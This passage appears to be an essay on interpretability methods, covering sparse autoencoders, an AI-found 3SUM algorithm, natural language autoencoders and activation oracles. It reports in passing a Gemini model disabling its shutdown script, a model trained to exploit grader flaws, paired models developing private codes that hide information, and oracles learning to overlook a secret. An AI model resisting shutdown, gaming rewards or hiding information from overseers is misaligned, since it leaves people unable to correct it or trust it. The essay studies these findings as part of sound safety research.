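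Arguments alone had less effect. The problem of uniqueness was in the theoretical literature on sparse coding before researchers trained SAEs on language models, but they still hoped that SAEs would find a model's true features. Opinion changed in 2025, after SAEs had performed worse than linear probes on practical tasks.

The last row of the table poses a problem for premise 3. Heap and colleagues made their discovery by running the automated pipeline on latents from many SAEs. Without automated labels, people would have had to describe and grade all those latents by hand, including the ones from networks that had learned nothing, and few would probably have volunteered. Automation helped expose a weakness in automated labelling because people had run it on a null case instead of on another dictionary.

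People chose to run that test, however, and made every other discovery in the table. This is the best evidence for premise 4, but it is weaker than it looks because for most of this period no agents could do the work, and once some could, researchers mostly asked them for better labels.

Conceptual work was also needed to explain the results of the comparisons. A linear probe revealed absorption, but it took an argument about the training loss to show that training favors it and that it wasn't an accident of one dictionary. After the experiment on harmful requests, Marks and Nanda disagreed about whether it had tested SAEs at all. A more modest version of premise 4 would therefore be that comparisons can reveal a fault, but deciding whether it lies in a label, a dictionary or the whole approach takes conceptual work. The record supports that version much better, though it still doesn't show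 that only people could do the conceptual work.

### Researchers converged on SAEs without any agents

People directed SAE research throughout 2024, so that year is a fair test of how well human direction protects a field from a shared error. A researcher who worked on AxBench, the benchmark on which SAEs performed poorly at steering, has given an unflattering account of what happened.

He says the turning point was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic released in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had amplified latents related to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in all its answers. The demonstration was memorable, but the researchers hadn't compared amplifying latents with simpler ways of getting the same behaviour, such as asking the model to talk about the bridge. For the next ten months, he recalls, people who referred to mechanistic interpretability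 often meant only SAEs. He met junior researchers who thought no other approach was conceivable.

In August 2024 he wrote publicly that the convergence seemed premature, because SAEs had no record of practical successes that would justify neglecting the alternatives. By his account, negative evaluations like this had little effect until influential insiders began to express doubts. Opinion then changed so abruptly that he considers the reversal irrational too. He thinks researchers should have spread their effort over several methods from the beginning.

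He is not neutral, because he works on causal methods that compete with SAEs and thinks people should have taken AxBench, among other evaluations, more seriously. His claim that critics had little influence also needs some qualification, because outside evidence influenced at least one group of insiders. Google DeepMind's team cited AxBench among its reasons for changing direction in March 2025. But the team agreed with his main point when it wrote that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs.

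He partly blames the lack of shared benchmarks. Some researchers at Anthropic had argued that a young field needs room to explore without fixed measures of success, since benchmarks can lead people to polish old ideas. He has some sympathy for this argument, but thinks the lack of benchmarks mostly helps groups that are already famous. An outsider with an unfashionable idea can get attention by doing well on a benchmark, but if there isn't one, they have to hope that people will listen.

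If this account is even roughly right, a field run entirely by people can have highly correlated errors. In older sciences, such errors have lasted much longer. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed in because they thought light waves must travel through something. Physicists gave it up only after an 1887 experiment by Michelson and Morley failed to support it and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity did without it.

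Agents that learned from the papers of 2024 would probably have favoured SAEs too, so they might not have done better than people did. But premise 4 compares agents with people, and the people in this case took most of a year to act on doubts that some of them had already published.

### An agent that refuted the assumption it was asked to build on

A single clear counterexample from any field would refute the general claim that only people can expose shared errors. One appeared in theoretical computer science in October 2026.

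The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. For decades researchers could reduce these times only by small factors, without lowering the exponents. They adopted the hypothesis that the exponents could not be lowered, and built a large part of the field of fine-grained complexity on it. A typical result in the field has the form "if you could solve problem B much faster, you could also solve 3SUM much faster". Anyone who believed the hypothesis could then conclude that B was hard too.

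Researchers strongly believed these two hypotheses. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022) listed them among the three main hypotheses of the field. The "even more believable" hypotheses in the title included versions of both for real numbers.

These hypotheses are all false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. The hypotheses ruled out any exponent below 2 for 3SUM and below 3 for shortest paths, however small the difference. The algorithms have no practical benefit for now. Even for a billion numbers, the 3SUM speedup of n^0.0008 is only a factor of about 1.02, and the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead would outweigh it.

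The algorithm came from an internal research model at Anthropic, a version of Claude. An employee was using it to investigate open problems in cryptography, including some constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. The employee asked the model to verify and improve these constructions. Instead it found an algorithm that solved the supposedly hard problem faster, first for typical cases and then for all of them. Nobody intervened during the session, which produced 16 million tokens of output.

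Its central idea concerns multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. Fast methods for this compute every entry of the result, but the problems at issue need only a small share of the entries. Claude's algorithm takes a method published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. The hard part is proving that this leaves out enough operations, since most of them contribute to many entries at once. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, starting from other methods, without success.

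This is close to what premise 4 rules out. The agent's task took an assumption for granted, just as a labelling agent takes its dictionary for granted. Experts who had worked on the assumption for decades supported it, but the agent refuted it without being given any hint that anything was wrong.

People still made important contributions. An employee picked the problems, and we can't tell from the report of one success how many other sessions failed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the algorithm, strengthened it and worked out further consequences. Six weeks later, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) published a solution to 3SUM that takes about five pages and avoids matrix multiplication. They also refuted a similar hypothesis about sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms,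 which the original approach couldn't do. They suggest that conceptual understanding may now matter more than small improvements to the exponents, several of which had appeared within days.

Even so, leaving the ideas to people and the calculations to machines would be a mistake. Chan and colleagues mention an earlier simplification that two researchers found with the help of swarms of agents. The main ingredient of their own version was published in 2010, in a paper about a different problem. People had the pieces for 16 years but didn't put them together until they knew that the hypothesis was false.

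What happened to the work built on the two hypotheses is also relevant to premise 3. Alman and Vassilevska Williams consider the outcome a great success for the field. A proof that a fast method for B would give a fast method for 3SUM remains true whether or not 3SUM is hard, and proofs of this form extended the new algorithm to dozens of other problems. Conclusions that depended on the hypothesis itself lost their support. For example, the hypothesis no longer gives researchers a reason to think it is hard to tell whether any three of n points in a plane lie on a line.

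A label belongs to one latent in one dictionary. If SAEs turned out to rest on a false assumption and people abandoned that dictionary for a different kind of unit, the label would have no obvious use. The artificial data, null baselines and probing datasets that researchers built to test SAEs would remain much more useful, because they can test other methods too. So the concern in premise 3 about wasted effort applies more to labels than to tests.

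### What proof checking changes

Mathematics is a favourable setting for an agent. Bowkis and colleagues use proofs as an example of work with clear criteria for success, and Carlsmith groups mathematics with the empirical sciences because people are good at checking mathematical work. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis overturned a basic assumption of a field, but it wasn't conceptual research by Carlsmith's definition.

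An agent looking for an algorithm can check its reasoning step by step and discard whatever fails. Other people can then check the result without trusting the agent. In this case, Anthropic also used a model to verify the paper's main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This removed any remaining room for error, but it happened only after the paper was complete, so Lean played no part in finding the algorithm or in first persuading Alman and Vassilevska Williams that it was correct.

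Some faults of SAEs can also be proved mathematically. There is a theorem that absorption lowers the training loss, and Dorrell proved another about how dictionaries split hierarchies. An agent could have found either theorem, and a computer could have checked the proof. These theorems are about idealised SAEs, but people can use them to decide which faults to look for in real ones, and agents can run the experiments to find those faults.

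It is harder to settle whether latents are the units a language model computes with, because there is no agreed definition of a unit. An agent could propose a definition and prove that latents don't meet it. Lean could confirm the proof, but not that the definition was the right one. Someone would have to judge the definition by thinking about it and seeing whether it led to useful experiments, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get this sort of judgement wrong. The 3SUM hypothesis didn't have this difficulty, since everyone already agreed on what it meant.

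Having a proof also affects who gets a hearing. People could accept the 3SUM algorithm without respecting Claude's judgement. The early critics of SAEs had no proof, and according to the researcher behind AxBench, most people in the field discounted them until someone with more standing raised the doubts. An agent that questioned the foundations of SAEs today would be in much the same position, or perhaps a worse one if people judged it by its agreement with published work, as in the tests that Haklay and colleagues criticised.

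## Whether better tests or different methods remove the problem

Researchers can decide what to do next before the dispute over SAEs is settled. They could use latents only as leads, or judge every method by how well it performs on practical tasks. They could also spend their automation budget on trying to refute a dictionary before labelling it, or replace SAEs with another method.

### Using latents only as leads

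Researchers who use latents only as leads can tolerate some wrong labels. For example, if a latent seems to separate people the model knows facts about from people it doesn't, a researcher can test that idea on new names without using the SAE again. A wrong label then wastes an afternoon at most. Google DeepMind's team still recommends SAEs for this kind of discovery. Anthropic was also still developing them in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced SAEs that work on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn.

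Checking labels does not protect against missing latents, because a gap in the dictionary gives researchers nothing to check and no warning. Checking also becomes the bottleneck, since a lab can buy far more labels than its staff could test, and people will be tempted to use the rest untested.

It's also unclear how much help researchers need to think of hypotheses. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at four cases in which Anthropic researchers had used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, to investigate a model's behaviour. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. The tool led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

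Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models, which couldn't have read about the cases, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. The cause the tool had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten in every case, and usually all ten times.

There are only four cases, and none relied on SAEs alone. Karvonen and colleagues accept that such tools can be valuable for scanning large numbers of transcripts for odd behaviour that nobody has spotted yet. But once people know what they want to explain, they mostly need a way to tell which hypothesis is right, and a label can't provide one.

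### Judging methods by practical tasks

Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach starts from a safety goal, such as catching a scheming model. Researchers then choose a proxy task for that goal that they can measure on today's models. They should choose a task only if success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. The team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

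The best argument for this approach is that a practical task doesn't depend on anyone's definition of a feature, so a bad result can count against a whole paradigm. It can also save a lot of work. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. Instead of examining activations, the team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

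The main danger is that doing well on a task stops being evidence of progress toward the goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task but fail at the goal, and to test on different data. That is sensible, but someone has to think of the right difference to test, which is the kind of conceptual work that premise 4 is about.

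In auditing benchmarks, the way researchers plant a hidden behaviour affects which tools look useful. Five of the tools in the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues read or alter a model's internals. On models trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour, with the milder form of training against confessing it, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on example conversations, success stayed at around 34%. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) also conclude that interpretability results on models with planted behaviours depend strongly on how researchers trained them.

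Other critics think the field is giving up on deep understanding too early. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing out values. Each experiment gives only a little information, and together they can mislead, whereas a proper debugger lets a programmer notice many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people can't tell when a safety method will stop working if they don't know why it works, which matters if future AI systems are very different from today's.

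Gao disputes the claim that ambitious work lacks feedback. One test he proposes is to replace a model's activations with the ones its explanations predict, and see whether the model still performs as well. This is much more demanding than scoring labels. If a dictionary lacked important features, the model should do worse, even if every existing label were accurate. Gao admits that all current methods score zero on the strongest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

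Gao's evidence of progress comes from models his team trained from scratch to have simple internal circuits. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. In the new models, about half a dozen channels and neurons could explain behaviours of similar complexity. It's much less clear that anyone can explain an existing model's behaviour with so few components, although Gao expects it to be possible.

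One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in their head. The commenter added that if the aim is only to give better-supported answers to particular questions, it's hard to see how the approach differs from pragmatic interpretability. The two camps seem closer than their names suggest, since Gao's replacement test is a task with a measurable result, and Google DeepMind's team accepts tasks that measure understanding.

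They disagree more about how long to persist without results. Another critic pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their discoveries would be good for. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do.

### Paying for refutations before labels

Automation could also make looking for faults cheaper. The table compares the cost of labelling a dictionary of 131,072 latents with the cost of a null baseline. It uses Andrylie and colleagues' price of about nine cents per latent for a label and two scores, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices for an agent.

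| Job | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Label and score every latent once | $12,000 |
| Label every latent with an agent | $51,000 to $223,000 |
| Train an SAE on a randomised model, then label and score 500 latents | 12 hours on one GPU, plus $50 |

The training time is a rough estimate for a small model, and larger models would take longer. Scoring 500 latents from the real dictionary for comparison would cost another $50. At a few dollars an hour for the GPU, the whole test would cost less than $200, which is under 2% of the cost of labelling everything once.

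A sample of 500 is large enough for this purpose. Suppose that label scores vary between latents with a standard deviation of 0.15. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

√(0.15²/500 + 0.15²/500) ≈ 0.0095

so the test could detect a gap of about 0.02. Labelling the other 130,000 latents would only make the average more precise.

A lab would save money only if it ran the test first and was prepared to act on the result. It should also vary its tests, since another null baseline on a similar model would probably repeat what Heap and colleagues found. Training a second SAE with a different seed costs about the same as another null baseline and requires no labels. A lab can also remove a latent's activity on a few words and check whether its score drops, which costs almost nothing.

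Agents can already attempt refutations in large numbers, at least for explanations of behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline in which Claude Opus 4.6 looks for something unexpected in another model's answers. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For the more thorough runs, they instruct it to refute the main rival explanations as well as confirm its own.

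In one case, for a function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma 3 27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the names seem to have caused it. A thorough investigation cost about $1.90, only slightly more than the most expensive agent-written labels.

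This works because anyone can change a prompt and run the model again. No equally direct experiment tests whether a latent is one of the model's units, so agents would have to rely on comparisons people already know about. Those might not expose a false assumption nobody has thought to question.

Rewarding agents for refutations would also produce false ones. The agent that improved an SAE on synthetic data had already reported that an idea failed, although a bug had kept the agent from testing it. Still, people can check one claimed refutation far more easily than 131,072 labels.

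### Splitting up parameters

Parameter decomposition splits up the network's weights, which do the computing, instead of the activations that pass through them. In a simple version, researchers write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The parts must add up to the original weights, and only a few should matter for any one input. One version of the method enforces this by training a small helper network to predict which parts matter, then weakening the others at random and requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same.

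This method fixes one weakness of SAEs, whose loss ignores how the model uses an activation. It tests its parts by their effect on the output, and it doesn't assume that every activation is a sparse mixture of directions. But it still assumes that the right description uses few parts at a time, and that assumption can make the answer depend on the data.

A layer that copies two numbers unchanged can be split into parts in more than one way. One split has a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. Another has one part for the direction (0.71, 0.71) and one for (0.71, −0.71). In both splits, the parts add up to the same weights. If the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split is sparser because it needs one part for each input and the second needs two. If the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second split is sparser. The layer's weights are the same for both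 sets of inputs, so the method's answer depends partly on which inputs the researchers chose.

Gao lists parameter decomposition as a promising direction. Researchers first tested it in 2025, on toy networks whose workings they already knew. One of these networks stored five features in two dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues' network did, and the method found one part for each feature. That is encouraging, but SAEs also looked good on artificial data, and nobody has a list of the correct parts of a large language model to check the method against.

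### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder is still trained to reconstruct activations, but it uses a passage of English instead of a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic presented the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from the description alone. They train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

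Training from scratch produces nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, written as guesses at what a model might be attending to. This brings the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

The method has no fixed dictionary and doesn't assume sparsity or straight directions. It might therefore detect that an activation represents Wednesday even if the days of the week lie on a loop, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reveal the loop itself.

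It has also produced useful results. In one test, an agent had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The cause was that researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data found this cause 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it. SAEs didn't reliably help agents find it.

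Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue against the new assumption that a description good enough to recover an activation must be true. A library's shelf mark is enough to find a book but doesn't describe the book's contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early system of this kind whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

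Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested the assumption by training two systems for Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one whose starting summaries were deliberately false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second explained 68%. But 99.3% of what the second system wrote was implausible. For example, it called a passage about exercise equipment a description of a book.

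Reinforcement learning didn't make the normal system more truthful either. The share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% while the reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner suspect that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few accurate details, especially the last word of the text, which even false summaries usually quoted correctly. A system trained on only the part of the summary about that last word still explained 67% of the variance.

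These were small systems with little training data. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about specific details were. It explained less of the variance (61%) than the small systems did, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether the claims are true.

Wrong details could even help the reconstructor. In a synthetic setting, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which false statements carried information about the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their systems, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction. But paraphrasing and translation both preserve false statements, so these tests can't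 rule out a code of this kind.

To make the descriptions more accurate, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims and penalized false ones during the last 50 steps of training. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but when they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that longer training could make the tool worse at some tasks, such as reporting the mathematical technique a model had used, even while reconstruction kept improving.

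In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) recover text from an activation and then have a separate model answer questions about that text. People can inspect the recovered text. The method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best alternative.

Both repairs check descriptions against the text the model was reading. That can catch an invented quotation, but it can't catch an invented account of what the model was doing with the text, which auditors most want to understand. To check those accounts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across several tokens and confirm them by other methods. In one experiment, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, converted the edited description back into an activation, and used the difference to steer Claude. The planned rhyme changed about half the time.

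The method also requires a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each description is around 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Karvonen and another group of colleagues introduced it in December 2025. Researchers train the oracle on activations for which they already know the answers, for example because they wrote the instructions the model was following. They hope it will also be right when nobody knows the answer.

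*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* makes the general case for training models like this. The post argues that an assistant trained to predict a model's behaviour from its activations would have to learn how the model works, and that people could then question the assistant. It also argues that sparse features are useful because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. Training such an assistant avoids the dispute over latents, but people then have to trust a second model they also don't understand.

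So far, trust in an activation oracle's answers would often be misplaced. Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles, which were right on 17% to 65% of samples, and argues that current oracles lack the reliable confidence estimates an auditor needs. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training in four ways but report only marginal gains in capability. Oracles can also respond to a question with a made-up answer. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles gave a made-up story about memorable brand names.

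Oracles can also learn to overlook information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models trained to keep a word secret. An ordinary oracle could recover the word from their activations. After further training on activations from those models, the oracle stopped reporting the word, although it could still be recovered from the activations. Someone relying on the retrained oracle would have had no reason to suspect that it was missing the word.

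Oracles have done reasonably well in auditing benchmarks. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, an agent with an oracle beat one with conversation alone on 8 of the 14 hidden behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on behaviours that nobody had planted. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with Gemma 3 27B and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to have a large effect on a particular behaviour. The pipeline had already tried each change, so the answer was known. Opus could work from the conversation alone or also use one of three tools.

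None of the tools helped. Across 1,294 claims, AUROC changed by −0.005 with an activation oracle, −0.012 with a natural language autoencoder and −0.005 with an SAE, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar with predictors from OpenAI and Google. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings for the tools was also unsuccessful.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are too easy to spot. Training a model to keep a word secret leaves traces of that word in its activations even when the conversation never mentions it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of the randomNum mistake was visible in the prompt. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit for only 0.6% of the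 changes that affected behaviour.

The experiment was limited because the tools could read activations but not alter them, and because some of the effects may be impossible to predict without running the model. Still, it shows how researchers can notice that a task has stopped tracking its goal. Researchers who had helped develop two of the tools noticed by building a second task that differed from the first in the right way, which they could do because they knew what happened when they changed the prompt. There is no such check on whether a model recognised a safety test without saying so, which is one of the things Anthropic now uses natural language autoencoders to find out.
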